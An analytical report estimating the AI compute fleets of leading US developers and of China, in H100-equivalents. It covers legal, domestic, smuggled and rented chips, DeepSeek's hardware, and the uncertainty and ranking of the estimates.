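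Epoch AI's list of record-setting data centers names Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 even in the entries for September 2024 and February 2025, when xAI was using it. Adding up past fleets from this list would count 100,000 to 200,000 H100e as Anthropic's more than a year before it had them.

Ownership is also becoming less clear. In October 2026, SpaceX agreed to lease about $40 billion of GPUs and related equipment from an entity managed by the investment firm Apollo, according to secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing. Each lease runs for about five years, starting in the first half of 2027. At the $26 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI assumes for servers and networking, $40 billion would equip about 1.5 GW. Under these leases, one company could own a chip while SpaceX operates it and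 a third company, such as Anthropic, uses it.

The new equipment may not all go to Memphis, either. Knuhtsen and colleagues found 3.6 GW under construction in November 2026, some of it at Starbase, SpaceX's rocket campus in Texas. Once the buildings there have chips, a count of the fleet will need to cover more than two campuses.

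## What Chinese developers have

Nearly all public estimates of Chinese computing power are for the country as a whole. Nvidia discloses its revenue from China but not from individual Chinese developers, and analysts estimate Huawei's total chip output without knowing who buys the chips. Smugglers hide their customers, and foreign cloud companies don't say how much computing power they rent to Chinese firms. Epoch AI therefore puts all official sales of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips to Chinese companies in one category.

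Epoch's data on chip users did not cover Chinese developers when it launched in September 2026. Epoch AI (2026) says this was mainly because of how far its research had progressed, since its staff know the American industry better. It considers the leading Chinese labs competitive in capabilities despite having fewer resources.

### The national total

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article by Aqib Zakaria in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, gives the fullest breakdown. Zakaria estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100e from four sources, counting chips acquired by about the end of 2025. That is about 14% of the 20 million H100e that the main chip makers had sold worldwide.

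| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The low and high ends of the total's range match the sums of the four estimates' low and high ends. If the errors in the four estimates are unrelated, a 90% range would be closer to 2.2 to 4.0 million.

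Estimates of China's share of the world total vary with what they count. Official sales alone put it at just over 5%, and adding Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips raises it to about 9%. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI*, which counts by location using customs records and Chinese production, reports that about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put China's share at 15%, based on an older dataset of more than 500 large systems, but the dataset includes only systems with public information.

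Zakaria's count of 1.8 million H100e inside China can also be checked against a government figure. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit speed, which Chinese statistics normally use, but only 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit speed.

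In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino calculates that serving and training Chinese models requires at least 558,000 H100e. He then assumes that the whole fleet is only 20% utilized, which implies a fleet of 2.8 million H100e. The match with Zakaria's total is weak corroboration because the estimate depends on the assumed utilization, and 40% would have given 1.4 million.

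### Chips bought legally

Legally sold chips are the easiest to count, because Nvidia designed special models for China in response to US export rules. After the US restricted the A100 in October 2022, Nvidia sold the A800 and H800, which have slower connections between chips but about the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100. The US restricted those a year later, and Nvidia replaced them with the much slower H20, which it sold until April 2025.

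| Chip | Number sold to China | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD chips | 35,500 | 22,000 |

These counts come mostly from Epoch AI's sales data. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion of H20s, or about 1.5 million chips at $12,000 each. The H20 accounts for three-quarters of the chips in the table but less than half of the computing power. Its share would be much larger if H100-equivalents measured memory speed. Epoch AI's median estimate for all of Nvidia's official sales to China is 400,000 H100e, slightly less than the 441,000 in the table.

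The market research firm IDC counted many more Nvidia chips, about 2.2 million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025 alone, according to the news site Dear Hueman. Most of these can't be H20s, since Nvidia sold only 1.5 million H20s over two years. IDC's count probably includes slower cards that the export rules allow, and it may include some smuggled chips. Nobody can convert the count to H100e without knowing how many of each chip it includes.

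The US government decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies could not order it for several months, and then only for specific institutions and applications. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had licenses but had shipped no H200s to China by the end of its fiscal quarter in January 2026. The Institute for Progress explains that the US rule includes a condition meant to protect supply for US customers.

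Each H200 counts as a full H100e, so large deliveries would quickly make the end-2025 total outdated. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, considered a hypothetical scenario in which China receives 3 million H200s in 2026. Those chips would double the national total, and CFR calculates that China couldn't produce as much computing power itself until 2028 or 2029.

### Huawei and other Chinese makers

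Huawei has sold more computing power in China than Nvidia has through official channels. Epoch AI notes that Huawei took the lead after H20 sales stopped. Through 2025, Chinese customers acquired about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C, based on Epoch's data. Together they total about 701,000 H100e, at roughly 0.34 H100e per 910B and 0.77 per 910C, although the 910C's 8-bit speed is an assumption.

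Epoch's count of 910Cs may be too high. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, so the other 350,000 in Epoch's count would have to date from 2024, which seems like a lot for a new chip. If the true total is 300,000 lower, the estimate of Huawei's computing power falls by 230,000 H100e, or by 130,000 if Huawei made 910Bs instead.

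Other Chinese makers have sold nearly as many chips as Huawei, but most of theirs are much slower. ChinaTalk counts about 1.2 million chips from these makers, equivalent to 204,000 H100s. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is the largest, with 470,000 chips (70,500 H100e). Baidu's Kunlunxin has sold 200,000 (26,000 H100e), Cambricon 170,000 (44,000 H100e) and Hygon 160,000 (27,000 H100e).

For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips, up from 800,000 in 2025. It bases the estimate on memory rather than factory space for processors. AI chips normally need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips, and China produces little of it. The estimate adds up the chips that each supply of memory can support:

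| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The Ascend 950 has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100. It is slower than its predecessor, the 910C, because Huawei made the processor smaller so that fewer would have defects. The whole year's output comes to 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of what Epoch expects from Nvidia. SemiAnalysis also finds that processor production isn't the constraint. It estimates that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, could produce tens of millions a year if it gave Ascend all its advanced capacity.

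The Institute for Progress has a much lower estimate of Huawei's output in 2026. The Hudson Institute reports that estimate as 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or roughly 160,000 to 400,000 H100e. Even the top of that range is less than half of Epoch's estimate, so Huawei's output is one of the least certain numbers in the Chinese count.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite photographs to estimate that Huawei's own campus in Inner Mongolia had 19,000 H100e in mid-2025 and 81,000 by August 2026, with 170 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power. The Huawei site gets only about 480 H100e from each megawatt, compared with about 1,200 for Nvidia's GB200.

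### Smuggled chips

Since April 2026, Epoch AI has estimated chips smuggled into China separately from official sales there. The smuggled chips don't add to the world total, because Nvidia booked the revenue when it sold them to the first buyer. Epoch assumes that most of them passed through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies, so they already appear in its data under other owners.

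Gregory Allen told the US House science committee in written testimony that, according to industry sources, large-scale H100 smuggling was under way by early 2024. He said there was no public evidence of it before October 2023. Some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first widely used estimate of how many chips were smuggled, in a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. They searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS (2025) describes those claims as patchy and likely unreliable. Grunewald and Fist combined the claims with other reports and estimated a median of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range of about 20,000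 to 800,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods. The first begins with cases in indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported.

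Epoch doesn't count these cases in full, since some chips may never have reached China. A simplified version of its calculation counts three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all the others, for about 190,000 H100e. Epoch also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate and that investigators have found about a quarter of all smuggling:

190,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 = about 610,000 H100e

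Epoch's full model gives a median of 530,000 H100e. The estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, and Epoch considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. In the simplified version of the model, a 10% detection rate gives 1.5 million H100e and an 80% rate gives 190,000.

The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds chips that buyers import without a middleman. This gives about 700,000 H100e for the two years. Combining both methods gives 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

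| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 H100e | not estimated | not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

ChinaTalk took its 2024 number from CNAS but counted every chip as one H100e, although CNAS assumed about a third were A100s. Using CNAS's mix of chips lowers ChinaTalk's total to 415,000. Epoch's total is higher mainly because Epoch assumes about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The Financial Times had found that the B200 was the most sought-after model on the Chinese black market and the easiest to get.

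A single case can change these estimates quickly. The Supermicro indictment raised Zakaria's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Trade statistics offer some independent evidence. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. This estimate covers only one route, and some of these chips may belong to cases already on Epoch's list, but it makes a national total far below 290,000 H100e hard to believe.

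### Chips rented abroad

American rules restrict the export of advanced chips to China, but as of early 2026 they generally allowed Chinese companies to rent the same chips in other countries. Ownership data doesn't show these rentals. Zakaria's median estimate is that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100e abroad, equal to 56% of the chips he counts inside China. Rental is the largest of his four sources of chips.

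He assigned a plausible range to each known overseas project, then added an allowance for undiscovered ones. The largest source of uncertainty is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. All four major American cloud companies declined to tell him how much of their computing power serves Chinese customers.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, similarly concludes that Chinese firms could increase China's computing power by more than 60% by renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity. This is a calculation of what is possible, since the cloud companies don't publish a figure.

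Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel between countries. A ChinaTalk reader convincingly objected that a training run inside a single Malaysian data center needs fast connections between the chips there, not to China. The reader considered Chinese limits on sending user data abroad a bigger obstacle.

### ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba

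Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, including H20s, slightly more than the 224,000 Hoppers it estimated for Meta. But if nearly all the Chinese orders were for H20s, each company's order amounted to about 35,000 H100e, less than a sixth of Meta's total.

Chips abroad could easily provide more computing power than those purchases. A cluster of 100,000 GB200s would provide 253,000 H100e, more than all the H20s that Nvidia sold to China. ByteDance is the Chinese company most likely to have that much capacity abroad, given the Oracle cluster and a project The Wall Street Journal reported with another provider, Aolani Cloud. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in Southeast Asia, for which Zakaria could give only ranges.

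Alibaba also gets chips from T-Head, its own chip unit. T-Head's 470,000 chips would add only 70,500 H100e if Alibaba kept them all, and T-Head may have sold some to others. Alibaba also had an order pending for AMD's MI308X, a chip designed for China.

Spending is a poor guide to how many AI chips Chinese developers have. ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the Chinese memory maker CXMT in 2026, but memory chips also go into ordinary servers. An estimate based on ByteDance's total capital spending would also include ordinary servers, and it would miss rented chips.

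Sometimes a company discloses the size of a training cluster, which sets a minimum for its total. Meituan, a food delivery company, reported training its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) concludes from the chips' limited memory that they were similar to Huawei's 910B. If so, the cluster had about 17,000 H100e.

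### DeepSeek

There is more public evidence about DeepSeek's fleet than about any other Chinese developer's, but the published numbers differ widely. In its technical report on V3, released in December 2024, DeepSeek wrote that it trained the model on 2,048 H800s. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster. A month after the release, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hoppers, which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of.

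These figures don't contradict each other. The first describes the chips for one training run, while the second includes those for experiments, other models, serving users and the hedge fund's trading. The difference also shrinks after conversion to H100e, because SemiAnalysis assumed that most of the 50,000 were H20s:

| Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
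| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| Total | 50,000 | 24,500 |

The V3 cluster was therefore about 8% of the estimated fleet by computing power and 4% by number of chips. Some commentators described the whole fleet as "50,000 H100s", which is about twice its estimated computing power.

Newer evidence comes from leaked minutes of a July 2026 investor meeting. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that, according to the minutes, DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia "H-series" GPUs, most of them delivered in the previous two months. Neither DeepSeek nor its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has confirmed the minutes. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that, days after Liang's remarks spread online, DeepSeek told investors it was suspending its next funding round.

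If "H-series" means H100s or H800s, the figure is close to the earlier estimate of 24,500 H100e. But if most of the 20,000 had only just arrived, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 before May, less than half of SemiAnalysis's early 2025 estimate. SemiAnalysis may have overestimated, or Liang may have left out High-Flyer's chips and rented ones. He was also raising money partly to buy chips, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage.

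Some of the new hardware was probably Huawei's. Cunningham reports that in a leaked transcript of the meeting, Liang said an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips was equal to 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. At 2.53 H100e each, 4,000 Blackwells would be about 10,000 H100e. Based on the Huawei chips' specifications, the allocation would be 8,000 H100e if they are Ascend 950s and about 12,000 if they are 910Cs. The chips made up roughly half of DeepSeek's fleet if it had received them all.

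Cunningham estimates from DeepSeek's revenue and prices that it processes 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day for paying customers. He estimates that 16,000 Ascends running mostly its smaller V4 Flash model could handle 11 to 17 trillion. The traffic estimate leaves out the free chatbot, and his calculation is theoretical, but the result suggests that DeepSeek doesn't need a large hidden fleet to serve its users.

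According to the minutes, DeepSeek believes it gets comparable results to leading American companies with about a twentieth of their computing power. The gap in the fleet estimates is even larger, with OpenAI at an estimated 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 87 times DeepSeek's 20,000. Liang may have been comparing only the computing power used for training.

TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek wants to add at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for inference. They would provide about 81,000 H100e, four times DeepSeek's reported fleet. At $20,000 per chip, which Epoch AI considers reasonable, they would cost about $3.2 billion, less than half the $7.4 billion DeepSeek raised in May.

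Supply is a bigger obstacle than money. DeepSeek's planned order equals half of the 320,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. The data centre in Ulanqab could start partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. It is planned to reach about 1 GW. The ordered chips would need less than a third of that, based on Epoch's power estimates for the same chip at Horinger.

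### China and one American developer

Whether all of China has more computing power than OpenAI alone depends on what is counted as China's. The table below adds Epoch's estimates of smuggled chips to ChinaTalk's other figures and compares the results with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025.

| Chips included | H100e | Relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.37 million | 0.8 |
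| Plus smuggled chips, low estimate | 1.66 million | 0.95 |
| Plus smuggled chips, central estimate | 2.03 million | 1.2 |
| Plus smuggled chips, high estimate | 2.97 million | 1.7 |
| Central estimate plus chips rented abroad | 3.05 million | 1.8 |

The chips inside China probably had slightly more computing power than OpenAI's if smuggled chips are included, and less if they are not. A large overcount of Huawei chips would erase that lead. Excluding the 230,000 H100e of Huawei 910Cs that may not exist lowers the central estimate for China to 1.8 million H100e, almost the same as OpenAI's.

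Cunningham estimates that in large training runs, one GB300 does as much work as eight to ten of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, although it equals only about 3.3 of them in H100e. On that basis, Huawei's 650,000 910Cs were worth about 160,000 to 210,000 H100e for training instead of 499,000, which again brings the total inside China close to OpenAI's.

The comparison also favors China because it compares chips delivered there with chips OpenAI already had running. If three-quarters of the chips inside China were running, the central estimate would be 1.5 million H100e.

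No Chinese developer can use more than a fraction of this total. Liang complains in the leaked transcript, as translated by the consultancy Momentum Works, that far too many Chinese companies are building foundation models and that this spreads resources thin. A company with a fifth of the computing power in the table, including smuggled and rented chips, would have had about 610,000 H100e, roughly as much as SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American developers.

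Chinese production won't close the gap with the American developers in 2026. Even if Epoch's estimate is right, Huawei will produce only about 880,000 H100e in the whole year. SpaceX added nearly that much at its Memphis campuses in the first six months.

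## How far off the estimates could be

Epoch AI bases its estimates for the five American developers on different kinds of evidence, so some are much more certain than others. The table lists the end-2025 estimates from the narrowest 90% interval to the widest, where width is the top of the interval divided by the bottom.

| Developer | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom | Main evidence | Largest source of error |
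|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 | Chips counted at two campuses | Chips rented elsewhere |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 | Its own power disclosure | Meaning of the power figure, and power per chip |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 | A rival's estimate of its power | The rival's accuracy |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 | A share of Google's fleet | The share |
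| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 | A share of Meta's fleet | The share |

The estimate based on counting sites is the least uncertain, and the two that depend on a lab's share of its parent's chips are the most uncertain. The parents' totals are much better known than the labs', and the same ratio is only 1.4 for all the chips Google owned and 1.5 for all of Meta's. The order is the same for the end of 2024, but the ratios for DeepMind and Meta's lab are 3.6 and 3.9.

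An interval shows how unsure the estimator is, but the estimator may be overconfident. Older estimates of the same fleets give some idea of how much these numbers change as new evidence arrives.

### A 2025 estimate of the 2024 fleets

Dean (2025) estimated the computing power of all five developers at the end of 2024 in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress. Dean estimated that Google had 21% and Meta 13% of the world total of 8.5 million H100e, and assumed that each used about 30% of its fleet to develop artificial general intelligence. For most chips, Dean's unit is nearly the same as Epoch's current one, so the two sets of figures are directly comparable.

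| Developer, end of 2024 | Dean, April 2025 | Epoch AI, September 2026 (90% interval) | Dean ÷ Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 200,000 H100e | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 0.99 |
| OpenAI | 460,000 | 386,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.19 |
| Google DeepMind | about 535,000 | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1.27 |
| Meta's AI lab | about 330,000 | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 1.34 |
| Anthropic | 360,000 | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1.72 |

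The near-perfect match for xAI is partly luck, because two errors cancel out. Dean counted all 200,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, although xAI was still installing some of them, and left out the chips xAI rented elsewhere. Epoch puts each error at about 33,000 H100e.

OpenAI is a better test, because Dean made the estimate before the company disclosed its power capacity. Reported costs implied that OpenAI rented an average of about 250,000 H100s during 2024, and Dean assumed that steep growth took it to 460,000 by December. OpenAI later said it had 0.6 GW of capacity at the end of that year. At 688 H100e per megawatt, that is enough for about 413,000 Hoppers. If the 0.6 GW refers to IT power, Dean's estimate was roughly 11% too high, which is a good result for an estimate based on annual spending.

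The estimate for Anthropic was much less accurate. Dean wrote that much of the 360,000 came from a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2s that Amazon had recently added. That cluster alone would be about 262,000 H100e, more than Epoch's estimate for the whole fleet. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025), a forum post about training hardware, also lists the cluster among 2025 systems. Dean probably counted chips that Amazon had announced but not yet finished installing.

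Dean's and Epoch's estimates for Google and Meta differ in two ways that partly offset each other. Dean's total for Google's fleet is nearly twice what Epoch thinks was running, but Dean assigned 30% of the fleet to the lab, while Epoch assigns 44%. The same is true of Meta. About half of the disagreement about the parent companies' fleets comes from the world total. Dean used 8.5 million H100e, but the total was about 6.7 million on Epoch's data. Google owned about 20% of that smaller total and Meta about 12%, almost exactly Dean's percentages. The other half of the disagreement comes from Epoch leaving out chips that weren't running yet.

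Dean also projected how much each company would add in 2025. Dean projected 1.6 million H100e for Meta, compared with about 1.5 million in Epoch's ownership data, and 2.2 million for Google, which added about 3.6 million. For xAI, Dean projected 1.3 million H100e based on an announced $30 billion of spending on AI servers, but the Colossus campuses gained about 390,000.

### Epoch's first estimate

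*Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) was Epoch's first estimate of this kind. It covered chips owned in mid-2024, so it had no figures for OpenAI or Anthropic. Voronoi lists the results as 1.24 million H100-equivalents for Google, 660,000 for Microsoft, 400,000 for Meta and 290,000 for Amazon.

The method was simpler than the current one. Epoch AI treated every Nvidia chip sold from 2023 on as an H100 and assumed an average price of $20,000 to $40,000. Its high estimate of each buyer's share of Nvidia's revenue was also about twice its low estimate. It left out Amazon's and Meta's own chips because there was no public evidence of large deployments. Leaving them out 18 months later would have omitted 700,000 Trainium2s in Indiana.

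In Epoch AI's 2026 models, Google already owned about 51% of its year-end fleet two quarters earlier, and Meta about 47%. The models don't list mid-2024 totals, but these shares imply roughly 690,000 H100e for Google and 390,000 for Meta.

The old figure for Google is 80% higher than the new one. Part of the gap comes from the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit speed, which halves the value of a TPU v4. Voronoi describes 320,000 of Google's 1.24 million as TPUs, but that was probably the Nvidia part, since one of Epoch's sources implied that the TPUs alone were worth about 650,000 H100s. Even if the other 920,000 were all TPU v4s, the change of unit would only cut Google's total to 780,000, which is still above the new figure. Google also had newer TPUs whose value didn't change, so the older count was probably too high as well.

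For Meta, the old figure of 400,000 covers only Nvidia chips, while the new one includes AMD's. If AMD's share was as large in mid-2024 as at the end of the year, the new figure for Nvidia chips alone is about 285,000, and the old one was 40% too high. If Meta had hardly any AMD chips by mid-2024, the two figures match.

These comparisons can show that an estimate agrees with later ones, but not that any of them is correct. You and Owen's figures and the newer ones come from the same organization. Dean used Omdia's purchase data, as Epoch does, and Epoch AI thanks Dean for feedback on its May 2026 article. For two of Dean's five estimates, the developer later published its own evidence (OpenAI's power figures and SpaceX's prospectus), and those two estimates came closest. The older and newer figures for DeepMind and Meta agree to within about a third, but nobody outside the companies has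 yet been able to check either set.

### Is the ranking known?

OpenAI's central estimate is 10% above DeepMind's, and their intervals overlap widely. A rough calculation can turn the intervals into probabilities. It treats each estimate as lognormal, which means that being too high by some factor is as likely as being too low by the same factor. The spread of each estimate is:

σ = ln(top ÷ bottom) ÷ 3.29

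If the errors are independent, the chance that developer A had more computing power than developer B is:

Φ[ln(median A ÷ median B) ÷ √(σA² + σB²)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. The spread is 0.17 for OpenAI and 0.28 for DeepMind, and the combined spread is 0.33. The logarithm of 1.583 ÷ 1.743 is −0.096, so DeepMind's estimate is 0.29 standard deviations below OpenAI's, which gives DeepMind a 38% chance of actually being ahead.

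| Comparison, end of 2025 | Chance if errors are independent |
|---|---|
| DeepMind above OpenAI | 38% |
| Anthropic above OpenAI | 8% |
| Meta's lab above OpenAI | 5% |
| Anthropic above DeepMind | 21% |
| Meta's lab above Anthropic | 32% |
| SpaceXAI above Meta's lab | 6% |

On these assumptions, there is about a 56% chance that OpenAI had the most computing power of the five, and a 36% chance that DeepMind did. These results fit Epoch AI's own assessment that OpenAI "may have had a narrow lead" and that SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

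The lognormal shape is only approximate for OpenAI. There is a 10% chance that its 1.9 GW is facility power, which would only lower the estimate, so the median is closer to the top of the interval than to the bottom. Fitting the curves to the ends of the intervals and ignoring the medians raises DeepMind's chance of being ahead to 46% and Anthropic's to 12%. If OpenAI did mean facility power and had about 1.2 million H100e, the probability that DeepMind was ahead is about 80%.

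### Why the errors aren't independent

The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are closely linked because both use power capacities from the same OpenAI memo. If the memo's 1.9 GW for OpenAI is facility power, its 1.4 GW for Anthropic probably is too, and both estimates should be lower. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors would reduce the chance that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI from 8% to about 3%. Such a correlation would make it easier to justify Epoch AI's description of Anthropic as "almost certainly well behind".

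The same correlation would lower DeepMind's chance only from 38% to 35%. The DeepMind and OpenAI estimates are probably linked, since both depend on how long chips take to go into service. A longer lag means less of Google's fleet was running and OpenAI had fewer of the newer, more efficient Blackwells.

Epoch AI also used its figures for OpenAI and Anthropic to guess DeepMind's share of Google's chips, so an error in either figure could carry over to DeepMind's.

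Other errors would move two companies' estimates in opposite directions. If Anthropic rented more TPUs from Google than Epoch thinks, fewer were left for DeepMind. Google and Meta both buy from Nvidia, and Epoch adjusts its estimates of the largest buyers' shares to match the total Nvidia reports, so a higher share for one leaves less for the others. But Google's and Meta's Nvidia counts would both fall if chips cost more than Epoch assumes.

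Overlapping intervals can make a ranking look less certain than it is. In Epoch AI's example, the intervals for two companies' Nvidia fleets overlap mainly because nobody knows exactly how many chips Nvidia sold. For any given sales total, the intervals may not overlap. Fixing the total helps more in ranking chip owners than in ranking DeepMind and Meta's lab, because the largest errors in those labs' estimates come from uncertainty about how each parent company divides its chips.

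Which chips are counted affects who ranks first more than any of these correlations do. DeepMind's figure includes the chips that run Gemini for Google's business customers, while OpenAI's probably excludes the chips that run its models for Microsoft's customers. Adding Epoch's high estimate of 25% for Microsoft's chips would raise OpenAI to 2.18 million H100e and cut DeepMind's chance of being ahead to about 17%. Including Microsoft's chips is fairer when comparing how much computing power runs each developer's models, but they should be left out when comparing how many chips each developer could move to research.

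### Errors outside the intervals

Leased chips are easy to count twice. In early October 2026, SpaceX's sites had about 1.7 million H100e running, but Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI rented roughly half of that. Counting the rented chips in both SpaceX's fleet and the customers' fleets would count 0.8 to 1.0 million H100e twice. State of AI, which publishes GPU counts by operator, notes that SpaceX owns Colossus 1 and leases it to Anthropic. Its count of Hopper GPUs includes H100-equivalents for Tesla and Meta, so the totals mix numbers of GPUs with H100-equivalents.

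Some chips could even be counted three times. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft rents computing power from smaller cloud companies and then rents it to its own customers. If OpenAI uses a CoreWeave chip through Microsoft, the chip could be counted in CoreWeave's owned fleet, Microsoft's cloud capacity and OpenAI's used fleet. To avoid this, Epoch keeps owners and users in separate datasets and subtracts chips rented to outsiders before estimating what a parent company's lab can use.

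Estimates based on announced capacity have larger errors. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would buy 400,000 GB200s for the Stargate campus in Abilene, according to Epoch AI's notes on chip ownership. About 100,000 were installed by that September, and the project hadn't reached 400,000 by April 2026. The reported price of $40 billion was about twice what 400,000 GB200s should cost, so it may have included other equipment or a later expansion.

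22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, added up Anthropic's computing deals and put its capacity at 2 GW at the beginning of 2026, compared with 1.4 GW in OpenAI's memo. At Epoch's efficiency figure for Anthropic's fleet, 2 GW would be 1.73 million H100e, slightly above the top of the 90% interval. 22V Research says its timing may be imprecise, and a sum of contracts can easily include capacity that isn't running yet.

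Spending commitments are even harder to convert into chip counts. Forlini reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists $417 billion of computing deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and last between one and 20 years. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, that sum would rent a million H100e for about 32 years. Without the payment schedule, nobody can tell how many chips the deals cover in a given year.

A misunderstood unit can also push an estimate far outside its interval. When Elon Musk spoke in 2025 of installing 110,000 GB200s at Colossus 2, *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* warned that this might mean only 55,000 chips, because people also use "GB200" for one of the two pieces of silicon in each chip. Counting only 55,000 would have lowered SpaceXAI's total to about 476,000 H100e, well below the bottom of its interval. SpaceX's prospectus later settled the question by listing the cluster's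 power as 210 MW. That is about 1,900 watts for each of the 110,000, which is right for a complete chip and about twice what one piece of silicon would need.

Epoch AI counts the chips available to a developer, whether or not they are in use. In a check on CoreWeave's revenue, it assumed that customers used 80% of the company's GPUs. If OpenAI also used 80% of its 1.74 million H100e, they would do the work of about 1.4 million fully used ones. The fleet estimate would still be correct, but using it to calculate how many models OpenAI could train or users it could serve would give too high a number.

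The intervals for DeepMind and Meta's lab also depend on ranges that Epoch AI chose by judgment. It calls its range for the Meta lab's share "vibe-sy" and acknowledges "some guesswork" in the models generally in its FAQ. Running thousands of simulations can't show whether a guessed range was wide enough. Epoch AI says it has enough evidence to rule out a very small or overwhelming share for DeepMind, and that its range is wide enough to cover the unclear boundary between DeepMind's work and the rest of Google's. That seems a reasonable defense of a range from a third to two-thirds, but a weaker defense of any particular number within it.

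Past revisions are a reason to treat even the better-supported intervals with some caution. The current interval for Google's TPUs extends 22% above the central estimate, yet Epoch raised its TPU estimate by 36% in January 2026 after changing its assumptions about when Google switched chips. Two months later, it cut its Trainium2 count by 44%. These revisions show how much an estimate can depend on a single assumption, but they don't prove that the intervals are too narrow, since a 90% interval should miss one time in ten.

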